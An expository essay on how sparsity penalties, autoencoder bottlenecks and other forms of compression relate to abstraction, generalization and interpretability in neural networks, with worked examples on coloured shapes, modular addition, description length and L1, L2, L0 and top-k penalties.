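# Compression and abstraction in neural networks: sparsity penalties, autoencoder bottlenecks and interpretability

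## What it means for a layer to compress and to abstract

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic that turns an input, such as a picture, into an output, such as a label. Training adjusts the numbers in that arithmetic until the outputs are right. Compression means doing the same job with fewer of those numbers, fewer active parts, or fewer bits passed from one stage to the next. An old idea in machine learning is that compression, besides saving memory, forces a network to find the rule behind its examples because it lacks the room to memorise them one by one. That rule should carry over to new cases and be easier for a person to follow. One version of the proposal would have a single layer fit some simple part of the data with as few adjustable numbers as possible, in the hope that it learns a reusable concept. Whether any of this is true depends a good deal on what "compress" and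 "abstract" mean, and researchers use both words for several different things.

### A layer for coloured shapes

Suppose a network receives pictures of red and blue squares and circles. A layer is one stage of the network's arithmetic. It takes a list of numbers from the stage before, multiplies them by its weights (the numbers that training adjusts, also called parameters), adds up the results, and usually applies a simple non-linear step, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The resulting list is the layer's representation of the picture. Each position in the list is a neuron, or unit, and the number there is its activation. A layer with two neurons represents each picture as a point in a plane, and a layer with 768 neurons represents it as a point in 768-dimensional space.

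A feature is a direction in that space, or a single unit, that stands for one property of the input, such as redness. Researchers disagree somewhat about what "stands for" means. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), requires that activity along the direction predict the concept and be causally relevant to it, so that turning the activity up or down changes the network's behaviour to match. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) gives an example of prediction without a feature: a layer with a red-square neuron, a red-circle neuron, a blue-square neuron and a blue-circle neuron. A linear probe (a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations) can detect "red" perfectly by adding the two red neurons. But each neuron represents a combination of colour and shape rather than red itself, so Olah would not say the layer has a "red"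 feature.

That layer uses what neuroscientists call a local code. Olah compares it with two alternatives. The differences are easier to see with sixteen objects, one for each combination of four colours and four shapes.

| Code | Neurons | Active for one object | Connections a later "red" detector needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local: one neuron per combination | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| Compositional: one neuron per colour, one per shape | 8 | 2 | 1 |
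| Dense: an arbitrary binary number per object | 4 | 0 to 4 | usually no weighted sum works |

The dense code is an extreme case of superposition, which means storing more features than a layer has dimensions. The term comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022). A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so a third feature must overlap with at least one of the others, and reading one then picks up some of another. This is tolerable if the features are rarely present together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that can be checked by hand and fits the coloured shapes well. One neuron goes up by 1 when a picture contains something red and down by 1 when it contains something blue. A later layer reads positive values as red and negative values as blue. The readout fails only when a picture contains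 both, because the two cancel and the neuron's value is the same as for a picture with neither. If each colour turns up independently in 5% of pictures, that happens in 0.25% of them, and the readout still accounts for about 95% of the variation in each feature. A purely linear readout accounts for at most half of the variation, however rare the colours are.

A neuron like this one is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. A polysemantic neuron does not prove that a layer uses superposition. If a two-neuron layer has colour on one axis and shape on the other, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both properties. Shi and colleagues point out that the two directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost.

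### Three things called compression

A layer has weight sparsity when most of its weights are zero, whatever the input. It has activation sparsity when only a few of its units are non-zero for any one input, and those units change from one input to the next. Its representation can also be small, with few dimensions or few bits. People easily confuse these properties, but a layer can have one without the others.

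In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI in which, at the sparsest, about one weight in a thousand was non-zero. They separately imposed a mild limit on activations, leaving one in four non-zero. The layers were not narrow either, because the method let them widen the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed. Activations can also be sparse without weight pruning. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that in Nemotron-H, an unpruned language model with 8 billion parameters, about 93% of the activations in the feed-forward layers (plain layers of the kind described above) were zero. According to *Sparsing Law* (2024), weight pruning removes parameters regardless of the input, whereas activation sparsity keeps them all and uses different ones for different inputs, with much less loss of performance.

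There is a neat construction in *Learning Neural Networks with Sparse Activations* (2024) that pulls the two apart completely. Split the input into two parts. The first part works as an address and switches on exactly one of many units; that unit then computes a weighted sum of the second part. Only one unit is ever active, but its weights can be as dense as anyone likes, and they need have nothing to do with the weights of the unit at the next address. (This is close to a lookup table, which should worry anyone who hopes that sparse activations alone will force a network to find general rules.)

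The distinction between having few units and having few active units predates modern deep learning. *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?* (Field, 1994) distinguished "compact" codes, which describe an image with fewer cells, from "sparse distributed" codes, which keep the same number of cells but use only a few for each image. Field argued that the mammalian visual system is near-optimal only by the sparse standard. Both kinds of code appear in autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input after passing it through a restricted middle layer, called the bottleneck. An ordinary autoencoder usually has a bottleneck narrower than its input, while a sparse autoencoder usually has a middle layer wider than its input but with few units active at once.

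A layer can compress its input even when it is wider than that input, provided few of its units are active at a time. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) measures this by treating a sparse autoencoder as a way of sending a message. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, represents each token (a word or piece of a word) in one of its layers as 768 numbers, which take 5,376 bits at 7 bits each. A published sparse autoencoder for that layer has 25,000 units, more than thirty times as many, but only about 65 are active at a time. For each active unit, the sender transmits its value, which takes 7 bits, and its address among the 25,000, which takes about 14.6 bits. The whole message takes roughly 1,405 bits, about a quarter of the original length.

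The comparison slightly overstates the sparse autoencoder's advantage, since its reconstruction captures 93% of the variance and the original list captures all of it. The receiver also needs the decoder, the table of directions that turns active units back into activations. At the same 7 bits per number, that table takes about 134 million bits. It is sent only once, and the bits saved by the shorter code add up to its size after about 34,000 tokens. The description length is the total number of bits needed for the model and whatever the model leaves unexplained.

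Counting bits also guards against two mistakes. The first is measuring a code's size by its number of neurons. The local code uses sixteen neurons and the dense code uses four, but identifying one object out of sixteen takes 4 bits in both. The second is assuming that activations near zero carry no information. Rippel (2013), in *On representation and sparsity*, notes that if a penalty only shrinks activations towards zero, a later layer can learn to tell the small values apart, so all the information is still there.

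Reducing the number of dimensions in a layer can also make its features overlap. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes this overlap as distortion that lets a network represent more features. On that view, a narrow layer may be very well compressed and, for the same reason, have features that are hard to separate.

### Three senses of abstraction

In the loosest sense, a layer abstracts when it drops detail, for example by keeping "square" or "circle" and losing the shape's position, size and colour. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026) describes the information-theoretic version, in which a system keeps the distinctions that matter for behaviour and discards the rest. Abstraction in this sense is a kind of compression by definition, so finding the two together would be unsurprising. The same paper acknowledges that information theory explains little about how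 the remaining information is organised. Losing information is also only part of what people usually mean by abstraction. *Learning Patterns and Abstractions from Perceptual Sequences* (2025), which concerns learning in people and machines, lists it alongside finding what instances have in common and dividing a continuous stream into discrete, recurring units.

In a more demanding sense, abstraction means building outputs from reusable parts. Computer programs are the standard example. In *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026), two snippets of code with related logic may justify a shared function when a programmer describes them together, even though neither would alone. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) defines the compositionality of a representation as its complexity divided by the complexity of the rule that assembles it from its parts. Representing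 every combination of a hundred colours and a hundred shapes takes 10,000 neurons in a local code, which has one neuron per combination, but only 200 in a compositional code, which has one for each colour and one for each shape.

However, because the compositional code reuses parts, it can represent two different scenes identically when the local code would distinguish them. It activates red, blue, circle and square for a red circle next to a blue square, and the same four for a blue circle next to a red square. The choice of parts also depends on which data they should shorten. The usual method scores a candidate part by how much it compresses the programs already seen, and a network under pressure to compress during training is likewise scored only on data it has seen. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) tests whether people instead pick parts that will compress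 future programs.

The remaining sense is the easiest to measure. It requires a layer to represent a concept with the same direction in every context. For example, the direction from circle to square should be the same whether the shapes are red or blue.

### The abstraction score

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, who also worked out how this alignment changes over training, define the score with just such shapes. Average the layer's representation over all red squares, do the same for red circles, and subtract. The result is an arrow *r*, the shape direction for red things. Blue squares minus blue circles gives another arrow, *b*. The abstraction score *a* is the cosine of the angle between them:

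*a* = (*r* · *b*) / (|*r*| |*b*|)

It is 1 when the arrows are parallel, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, with the average red circle at (0, 0) and the average red square at (2, 0), so *r* = (2, 0). The average blue circle is at (0, 3). If the average blue square is at (2, 3), then *b* = (2, 0) and the score is 1. If it is at (1.6, 4.2), then *b* = (1.6, 1.2), which also has length 2, so the score is 3.2 / 4 = 0.8. If it is at (0, 5), then *b* = (0, 2) and the score is 0.

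A classifier trained only on red shapes learns to use only the direction *r*, which here is the first neuron. Blue squares and blue circles are 2 units apart in all three layouts, but the classifier can use only the part of that gap that lies along *r*. That part equals the length of *b* times the score, which gives 2, 1.6 and 0 for the three layouts. Yang and colleagues use this to approximate the error rate on blue shapes as Φ(−*a*|*b*| / 2σ), where σ is the scatter of individual blue pictures along *r* and Φ is the cumulative bell curve. With σ at 0.5, the error is about 2% at a score of 1, about 5% at 0.8, and 50% at 0, the same as guessing.

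The formula assumes that someone resets the classifier's cut-off to the midpoint of the blue shapes. This assumption matters because if turning a shape blue also moved it far in the "square" direction, the old cut-off would label every blue circle a square even if the two arrows were perfectly parallel.

A layer can score low and still carry information about shape. Even in the layout that scores 0, a classifier trained on all four groups can separate squares from circles with one straight line. The local code also scores exactly 0, though shape is perfectly readable from it. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the measure as the "parallelism score", reports a similar result in monkeys' brains. The study recorded 1,378 neurons during a task with eight kinds of trial, which can be split into equal halves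 in 35 ways. Decoders could read nearly all 35 splits, but very few splits transferred, meaning that a decoder also worked on kinds of trial absent from its training. In one frontal area, just after an image appeared, a decoder read the current context with about 90% accuracy, but transfer was at chance. In an artificial network that learned to sort handwritten digits into odd or even, and large or small, all 35 splits were readable and only the two it had learned transferred.

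Bernardi and colleagues also found that shared directions do not require a small representation. The recorded activity had more usable dimensions than a minimal code for the same variables, yet several variables still transferred well. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether this kind of abstraction is linked to compression, unlike abstraction in the sense of dropping detail. *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (2024) extends the measure to more than two properties. It takes the difference for one property while holding the others fixed, then compares that difference across settings of the others. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) applies the parallelism and transfer measures to language models.

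### What counts as interpretable

Researchers mostly accept three kinds of evidence that a person can understand some part of a network. The first is a short description, such as "active on red things", that predicts when a unit is active. The second is a small circuit, which is a set of units and connections that carries out one behaviour. Gao and colleagues measure circuit size by counting connections, and they say that size is only a proxy. The third is an edit that has the expected effect. For example, turning down the "red" direction stops the network from outputting "red". *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines whether a person can understand individual weights.

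Passing one test does not guarantee passing another. For example, a description may fit a unit well even if the rest of the network does not use that unit. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, from showing that the information is present in the representation to giving an account that correctly predicts the results of experiments it was not fitted to.

Pruning means removing weights or units from a network while trying to keep its performance. Ablation means switching off a part, or fixing it at its average value, to find out what depends on it. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it describes what the original network does, beyond giving the same answers. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes *behavioural* faithfulness, where the outputs match, from *explanatory* faithfulness,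 where the intermediate steps match too. Tests of circuits mostly use the behavioural standard, and circuits often meet it only in part. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) found that most of the circuits it examined reproduced the model's correct answers far better than its mistakes. A circuit that answers a question correctly when the model gets it wrong omits whatever caused the model's error.

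The argument for compression depends on two claims that need separate tests. The first is that compression leads to abstraction, so that a network with fewer weights, active units or dimensions comes to use shared directions and reusable parts. The coloured shapes give some reason for doubt, since going from sixteen neurons to eight produces separate representations of colour and shape, but going on to four destroys them. The second claim is that compression makes a network easier to interpret. This could be false even if the first claim is true, because, as Barez and colleagues stress, a network's concepts need not be ones that people have words for. It could also be false for a simpler reason, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi illustrate with a zip file that is shorter than the original but in general no easier to understand.

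## The theoretical case that fewer parameters favour a rule

The proposal to have a single layer learn a reusable concept comes down to four steps:

1. Choose a part of the data that follows a simple rule.
2. Train a layer to fit that part.
3. While it trains, penalise the parameters it uses, for example by adding the sum of the weights' absolute values to the error that training reduces.
4. Train on the rest of the data, with the capacity that the penalty saved.

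The forum post *Regularization Causes Modularity Causes Generalization*, which its author labels exploratory, describes penalties like the one in step 3 as making parameters "pay rent". It argues that a network under such a penalty splits into loosely connected modules, and that modular networks generalise better. A few experiments with pruning and simulated evolution are thin evidence for an argument with that many steps. A more basic reason to expect a rule requires only counting.

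### A table grows and a rule does not

In addition modulo 113, you add two whole numbers between 0 and 112, and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. So 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. A network can store the answers as a table, with one entry for each question in its training data, or it can learn the rule. Each answer is one of 113 numbers, so storing it takes log₂(113), or about 6.8 bits. The table doesn't need to store the questions, because the network only has to supply answers. The rule takes the same number of bits however many questions there are. Suppose, for illustration, that encoding it in the weights takes 3,000 bits.

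| Examples | Table (bits) | Rule (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 682 | 3,000 |
| 440 | 3,001 | 3,000 |
| 2,000 | 13,640 | 3,000 |
| 12,769 | 87,087 | 3,000 |

The rule takes fewer bits to store than the table once there are more than about 440 examples. A network penalised for every bit it uses should therefore memorise a small dataset but learn the rule behind a large one. Only the rule can be used to answer questions that were not in the training data.

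The 3,000-bit figure depends heavily on the learner, as does any measure of a rule's simplicity. In Python, the rule can be written as (a+b)%113, which takes nine characters, or 72 bits, and would break even at 11 examples. A network has no remainder operator and must build one from multiplications and additions.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, measured a version of these two quantities in small transformers (the network design behind most language models) trained on this same task. They used random answers to produce networks that could only memorise. To produce networks that used only the rule, they trained on large datasets and checked the networks' internals. They then measured the overall size of the weights each network needed to reach a given confidence. This size rose with the number of examples for memorising networks and stayed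 flat for rule-following ones. They estimated that the crossover, where the two sizes are equal, was somewhat below 1,500 examples. That figure is not comparable with the 440 above because the units differ. The sizes also varied a lot between training runs, and some memorising networks needed smaller weights than some rule-following ones. They used the crossover to explain grokking, a late switch from memorising to the rule.

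The counting argument implies that the "simple part of the data" in step 1 must follow a simple rule and still contain many examples. A hundred easy sums take only 682 bits to memorise, so the penalty pushes the layer towards a table. Sometimes no suitable subset exists. If the rule for a smaller modulus also took 3,000 bits, then for every modulus up to 25 the complete table would take fewer bits than the rule, and no amount of data would help. Varma and colleagues make the same point about tasks with few possible inputs.

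Step 4 also has a weakness. The network can use whatever capacity the penalty saves to memorise the rest of the data, so the pressure towards a rule lasts only while the penalty is applied.

### The shortest rule may be the wrong one

Suppose the subset contains all the sums in which both numbers are 56 or less. There are 3,249 of them, far more than the break-even point. But the largest total is 112, so none of these sums wraps around, and the shortest rule that fits them is ordinary addition. That rule gives the wrong answer for 6,328 of the 12,769 sums, about half.

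The coloured shapes example can fail in the same way. If every square in the subset is red and every circle is blue, a layer can sort squares from circles by colour alone. Colour is probably easier to compute than shape, so a penalty on parameters makes the layer more likely to rely on colour.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, worked out when this happens, using two-part description length. Imagine sending someone the labels for a set of pictures that they already have. First you send a model, which takes *L* bits. Then you send whatever the model fails to predict: a label to which the model gave probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing. If the labels cost *c* bits each on average, the total for *N* pictures is

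total = *L* + *cN*

A simple shortcut has a smaller *L* but a larger *c* than the proper rule, so the proper rule becomes the shorter description once *N* exceeds the difference in *L* divided by the difference in *c*.

For example, say the colour rule takes 50 bits to describe, the shape rule takes 1,000 bits, and shape predicts the label perfectly. If colour is right 90% of the time, each label takes 0.469 bits to encode under the colour rule, and the shape rule gives a shorter total description of rule and labels after about 2,000 pictures. If colour is right 99% of the time, this happens after about 11,800 pictures, and if colour is always right, it never happens.

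Marty and colleagues tested this on pictures of handwritten digits. The network had to decide whether a digit was smaller or greater than 5, and the digit's colour was a partly reliable clue. They estimated *L* for each clue by training networks on data in which only that clue was informative and adding up the extra error the networks made before they had learned it, so a "simple" clue was one that networks learned from few examples. Across many settings, the dataset size at which the theory predicted that networks would switch clues correlated at 0.976 with the size at which they did. The trained networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt switch because it covers only models that use one clue each.

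More data did not always help. In other runs, each picture also carried a watermark from a set of arbitrary patterns that differed between sources of pictures. The watermarks predicted the label very well but took many bits to learn. The networks relied on the digit's shape when they had a moderate amount of data, but switched to the watermarks when they had a lot, and the watermarks would be useless for pictures from a new source.

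This is a serious problem for step 1, because restricting the data to a simple part tends to remove the exceptions, such as blue squares, that put a shortcut at a disadvantage. Putting them back requires knowing in advance which properties the layer should learn to separate.

### What compression guarantees

A general theory of learning also uses two-part description length, and takes the best model for a dataset to be the one that gives the shortest total description. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that transformers have training objectives of this kind that come close to the ideal in the limit, with guarantees like those for Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces the data). It also acknowledges a gap between such theory and the objectives people can use in practice.

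Short models come with a guarantee about new data. There are at most 2^*L* models with a description of *L* bits, so if *L* is small there are few candidates, and it is unlikely that a bad one fits a large dataset by luck. For an error rate between 0 and 1, and *n* independent training examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((*L* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*)

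With the 3,000-bit rule for addition, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the added term is 0.32. The rule's true error is zero, so the bound is loose, but it excludes guessing. For a table that grows by 6.8 bits with every example, the added term is about 1.5 no matter how many examples there are, so the bound is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

Until recently, bounds like this were also uninformative for language models of useful quality, because the models have so many parameters. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, derived a bound that holds for text, where successive tokens are not independent. They applied it to Pythia, a family of open language models, at points in training where the models had seen about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the best ratio for a fixed computing budget. In their worked example,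 rounding each weight to 3 bits guarantees that the loss on new tokens is at most about 1.8 nats above the training loss (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The training loss is around 2 nats, so the loss on new tokens is at most about 3.8 nats, compared with 11 for random guessing.

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, improved on this by not sending weights. A "student" model generates candidate training samples from its own predictions, and a "teacher" model, trained on real text, picks the one the student trains on. The receiver starts with the same student and random seed, so it can regenerate the candidates, and the sender transmits only the number of the chosen one. This takes few bits when the student's predictions are already close to the teacher's. The receiver repeats the training and ends up with the same trained student. For models with the 20-to-1 balance of text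 to parameters, the code came to about 1 bit per parameter. It gave a tighter guarantee than an idealised method that rounds every weight to 4 bits without losing accuracy.

Most surprisingly, Qiu and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer bits to reach the same loss, even as the number of parameters grew a hundredfold. They suspect that part of the advantage comes from the extra computation that larger models use in decoding. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a proposal to minimise the number of parameters.

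Two qualifications apply to all of this. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a bound obtained by compressing a model covers the compressed model and may not hold for the original. Qiu and colleagues' bound, for example, covers the student and not the teacher. Finzi and colleagues say their argument shows that the models contain little information relative to their training data, but doesn't explain why.

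The bounds give almost no information about abstraction. The length of Qiu and colleagues' code depends only on the outputs of the student and teacher. Two students that gave the same outputs throughout training would get the same length, even if only one had a clean direction for "red". The bounds also assume that new data come from the same source as the training data, whereas the abstraction score measures transfer from red shapes to blue ones, which is harder. If every square is red in both the training data and the new data, the colour rule's guarantee holds, and it is better than the shape rule's because the colour rule is shorter.

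*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives a bound that replaces the length of the model with the number of nats needed to specify a pool of at most *P* concepts from *m* candidates. This is at most *P* ln(e*m*/*P*), or about 4,200 nats for 1,000 concepts out of 25,000. The bound also includes allowances for the accuracy lost by relying on the pool. A model that needs only a smaller pool has a better guarantee. But the formula only counts the concepts, so a thousand meaningless directions would give the same result as a thousand that a person could name.

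### Why counting parameters is the wrong measure

Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics developed by Watanabe, offers an explanation of how a model with more parameters can have a shorter description. In the classical theory, describing a model with *d* parameters takes about (*d*/2) log *n* bits when there are *n* examples, because the examples determine each parameter only to a precision of about 1/√*n* and further digits are not worth sending. With a million examples, each parameter takes about 10 bits. The classical theory assumes that every setting of the parameters gives a different model, but in neural networks many settings give exactly the same one.

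Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) proved in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that such models have a two-part code whose leading overhead is λ log *n*. The learning coefficient λ replaces *d*/2 and can be far smaller. It describes how quickly the set of near-optimal parameter settings shrinks as the threshold for "near-optimal" becomes stricter.

The difference appears even in a model with one weight. Suppose the weight's best value is 0, and moving it to *w* raises the loss by *w*². If we tolerate a rise of up to 0.0001, the weight can be anywhere between −0.01 and 0.01, and specifying that interval within the range −1 to 1 takes about 6.6 bits. If the loss instead rises by *w*⁴, the same tolerance allows any weight between −0.1 and 0.1, which takes about 3.3 bits to specify. Both models have one parameter and use it, but λ is ½ in the first and ¼ in the second.

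The online essay *Simple versus Short* describes a stranger consequence. It considers computer programs in which each symbol has some small chance of being misread. A symbol adds less to λ if the program still gives the right output after misreading it. A program can gain this protection by running its calculation several times and taking a majority vote. So of two programs that are equally long and equally accurate, Bayesian learning favours the one that corrects its own errors. The essay is careful to say that nobody knows whether ordinary network training has the same preference. If it does, a penalty on the number of parameters works against it, because spare copies are what such a penalty removes. (That might be good for interpretability. Redundant parts are hard to study, since switching one of them off changes little.)

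Urdshals and colleagues compared λ with compressibility in Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5, and recorded how many distinct values per weight the model needed at that point. Over much of training, this number rose linearly with the estimated λ (R² = 0.98). Their theory predicts this linear relationship, although some correlation is unsurprising because both quantities grow during training. They warn that the estimates of λ are sensitive to the estimation method's settings and probably differ from the true values.

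I don't think this refutes the table-versus-rule argument, which requires only that memorising more cases takes more capacity, however capacity is measured. It does undermine step 3, because a network with fewer non-zero weights than another may still be more complex. Removing a weight that does nothing reduces the penalty set by λ without changing what the network computes.

### When sparse readouts identify the right features

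The results so far don't address what a layer's directions represent. Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022) proved the closest theorem on that question in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*. In their set-up, a shared network turns each picture into a list of features, and each of many tasks has its own head, which computes a weighted sum of those features. The key assumption is that each task depends on only a few of the underlying factors, such as colour, shape and size, and that different tasks depend on different ones.

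The two-neuron layer from earlier shows why this helps. After the 45-degree rotation that mixed colour with shape, a task about colour needs two features instead of one. This makes the unrotated layer better when the heads must be sparse, but makes no difference when they can use any number of features, because each head can undo the rotation. According to the theorem, if there are infinitely many tasks, the shared network allows a perfect fit, and no head uses more features than its task requires, then the network's features must be the true factors, apart from their order and scale.

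The theorem requires four assumptions about the data and the tasks, plus a technical condition that ordinary regression meets. Each of the four can fail when the data are coloured shapes of different sizes.

| Condition | A case where it fails |
|---|---|
| The factors vary separately enough to span the whole space | Every square is red and every circle is blue |
| The tasks between them involve every factor | No task depends on colour |
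| Tasks that use the same factors weight them in varied ways | The only tasks are colour plus shape, shape plus size, and colour plus size |
| For each factor, the tasks that omit it together cover all the others | Every task that depends on size also depends on colour |

In the third case, a layer could have those three sums as its features. Each head would then need only one feature, rather than two with the true factors, so the sparsest solution would be wrong. Any short, fixed list of tasks carries some risk of this. In the fourth case, Lachapelle and colleagues conjecture that the method would still separate groups of factors but leave the factors within each group mixed.

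Nobody knows how many features each task requires, and searching for the sparsest heads is intractable, so Lachapelle and colleagues used a penalty on the size of the weights instead. On artificial images with known factors, this method recovered the factors well at some penalty strengths, even when they were strongly correlated. But accuracy on held-out data can't be used to choose the right strength, because a layer with mixed features can predict just as well.

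The theorem supports a different procedure from the one at the start of this section. It requires sparsity only in the heads, so the shared network can be arbitrarily large and dense. It also requires many tasks that overlap in varied ways, whereas a layer trained on one simple part of the data has only one task. The first condition also rules out exactly the subsets that make shortcuts likely.

### Whether the shortest rule uses human concepts

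The "true factors" in the theorem are whatever factors the tasks depend on sparsely, and they need not be ones that people recognise. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to hope that they are. The review *Natural Abstractions* divides the hypothesis into two claims. The first is that a wide range of minds and machines learn similar abstractions, and the second is that these abstractions consist of information that is repeated in many places in the world. For example, one can work out the speed of a turning gear from any small patch of it, while information about the exact motion of a single atom is found nowhere else.

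*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) turns part of this into a theorem. Suppose Alice and Bob make identical predictions about two parts of the world but may use different internal concepts. Alice's concept is a "natural latent" if you can work it out from either part alone and, once you know it, neither part helps you predict the other any better. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium comes close, because two distant regions share the same temperature and their molecules are otherwise unrelated. Alice's concept is guaranteed to be a function of any concept of Bob's that accounts for the connection between the two parts if and only if hers is natural in this sense.

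This fits the case for compression quite well. If a natural latent exists, any concept that accounts for the connection must contain at least the information in that latent. So if Bob compresses his concept as far as he can while still accounting for the connection, he ends up with the same information as Alice.

The main difficulty is that the theorem applies only if natural latents exist. Wentworth and Lorell state that they do not always exist, even approximately, and the theorem gives no reason to think that they exist for the concepts people care about. The theorem also has limited implications for interpretability, because the function from Bob's concept to Alice's could be very complicated. Bob's concept could be a complete record of one part of the world, and Alice's would still be a function of it. The information in a human concept can therefore be present in a network without being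 a direction that anyone could find.

Other parts of the programme are less secure. *Natural Abstractions* describes several of the programme's arguments as informal. It also reports that Wentworth found an error in the proof of one hoped-for result and gave an 80% chance that the result itself is false. Charlie Steiner, an earlier critic, suggested that there may be so many similar natural abstractions that a network and a person could settle on different ones.

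The evidence from real networks is mixed. *Natural Abstractions* cites some image networks that developed similar features and circuits, and others with features that appeared in one network but not in another. Even when networks learn a general rule, it can differ from the one people use. To add modulo 113, people add and then subtract 113 if they need to, while the networks that Varma and colleagues studied learned a rule based on trigonometry.

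## How sparsity penalties and autoencoder bottlenecks compress

The proposal to train one layer on a simple part of the data adds an L1 penalty, the sum of the weights' absolute values, to the error. The more common L2 penalty is the sum of the squared weights. L1 sets some weights to exactly zero, whereas L2 only makes them smaller.

### One weight under each penalty

Suppose the error on the training data is (*w* − *a*)², so that a weight *w* would settle at *a* if there were no penalty. With a penalty of strength λ, training minimises one of these totals:

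L1 total = (*w* − *a*)² + λ|*w*|

L2 total = (*w* − *a*)² + λ*w*²

Let *a* be 0.4 and λ be 1, and start the weight at 0. Raising the weight to 0.01 lowers the error by about 0.008. The L1 penalty rises by 0.01, which is more than the error fell, so the best value is exactly 0. The L2 penalty rises by only 0.0001, so raising the weight lowers the total of error and penalty until the weight reaches 0.2. L2 can't hold a useful weight at exactly zero because the square of a very small number is far smaller than the number itself. In general, L2 divides each weight by 1 + λ, while L1 moves each weight towards zero by λ/2 and stops if it gets there.

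The table shows these rules applied to four weights, with λ = 1. It also includes L0, which counts the non-zero weights, and the top-k rule, which keeps the *k* largest entries of a list and sets the rest to zero.

| Value without a penalty | L2 | L1 | L0 | Top-k, with *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

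L0 is usually what people want to reduce. It adds the same amount for every non-zero weight, regardless of size, so it removes the weights that aren't useful without shrinking the rest. But ordinary training follows slopes, and L0 has none to follow because it is flat everywhere except for a jump at zero. L1 has a slope and still produces zeros, but it also shrinks the weights it keeps. The largest weight in the table falls from 2 to 1.5, although it is clearly useful.

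The penalties also differ when two weights do the same job. Say two inputs are copies of each other, and their weights must add up to 1. L2 adds 0.5 if the weights are equal and 1 if one of them does all the work, so it spreads the job out. L1 adds 1 either way, and the slightest advantage for one input is enough to make using it alone the best solution. (The exact zeros exist only at the minimum. An ordinary training step tends to jump back and forth across zero, so programs that need true zeros apply the subtract-and-stop rule directly, or cut off the tiny weights at the end.)

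### Removing whole neurons, and keeping the largest

An L1 penalty can remove most of a network's weights and still leave every neuron with a few, whereas the group lasso removes whole neurons. It groups all the weights leaving a neuron and penalises the square root of the sum of their squares. If every weight in the group reaches zero, the neuron no longer affects later layers and the engineer can delete it.

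*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) applies the same penalty to groups of activations and gives the solution, which multiplies the whole group by 1 − θ/length, or by 0 if that is negative. With θ at 0.5, a group with weights (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (2.7, 3.6), while a group with weights (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and becomes (0, 0). For a group of one number, this is the L1 rule. The group lasso therefore shrinks what it keeps, as L1 does, but it also keeps small weights that are grouped with large ones. It turns (3, 0.4) into about (2.5, 0.33), where L1 would give (2.5, 0).

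A code for many inputs needs to limit both the number of units used for each input and the total number of units. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) has a separate penalty for each. An L1 term penalizes the units active for each input. A second term adds up each unit's largest activation across the dataset, so a unit avoids this penalty only if no input uses it. In terms of description length, the L1 term represents the length needed to describe the inputs, and the second term represents the length added by including a unit in the model.

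Top-k avoids shrinkage because it doesn't change the activations it keeps. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. They took trained sparse autoencoders, fixed the decoder and the choice of active units for each input, and searched for the activations that gave the best reconstruction. In autoencoders trained with L1, this search tended to raise the activations, as expected if L1 had made them too small, but in top-k autoencoders it showed no such bias. Top-k also gave better reconstructions for the same number of active units. Correcting the activations removed only part of that advantage, so shrinkage can't be the whole explanation.

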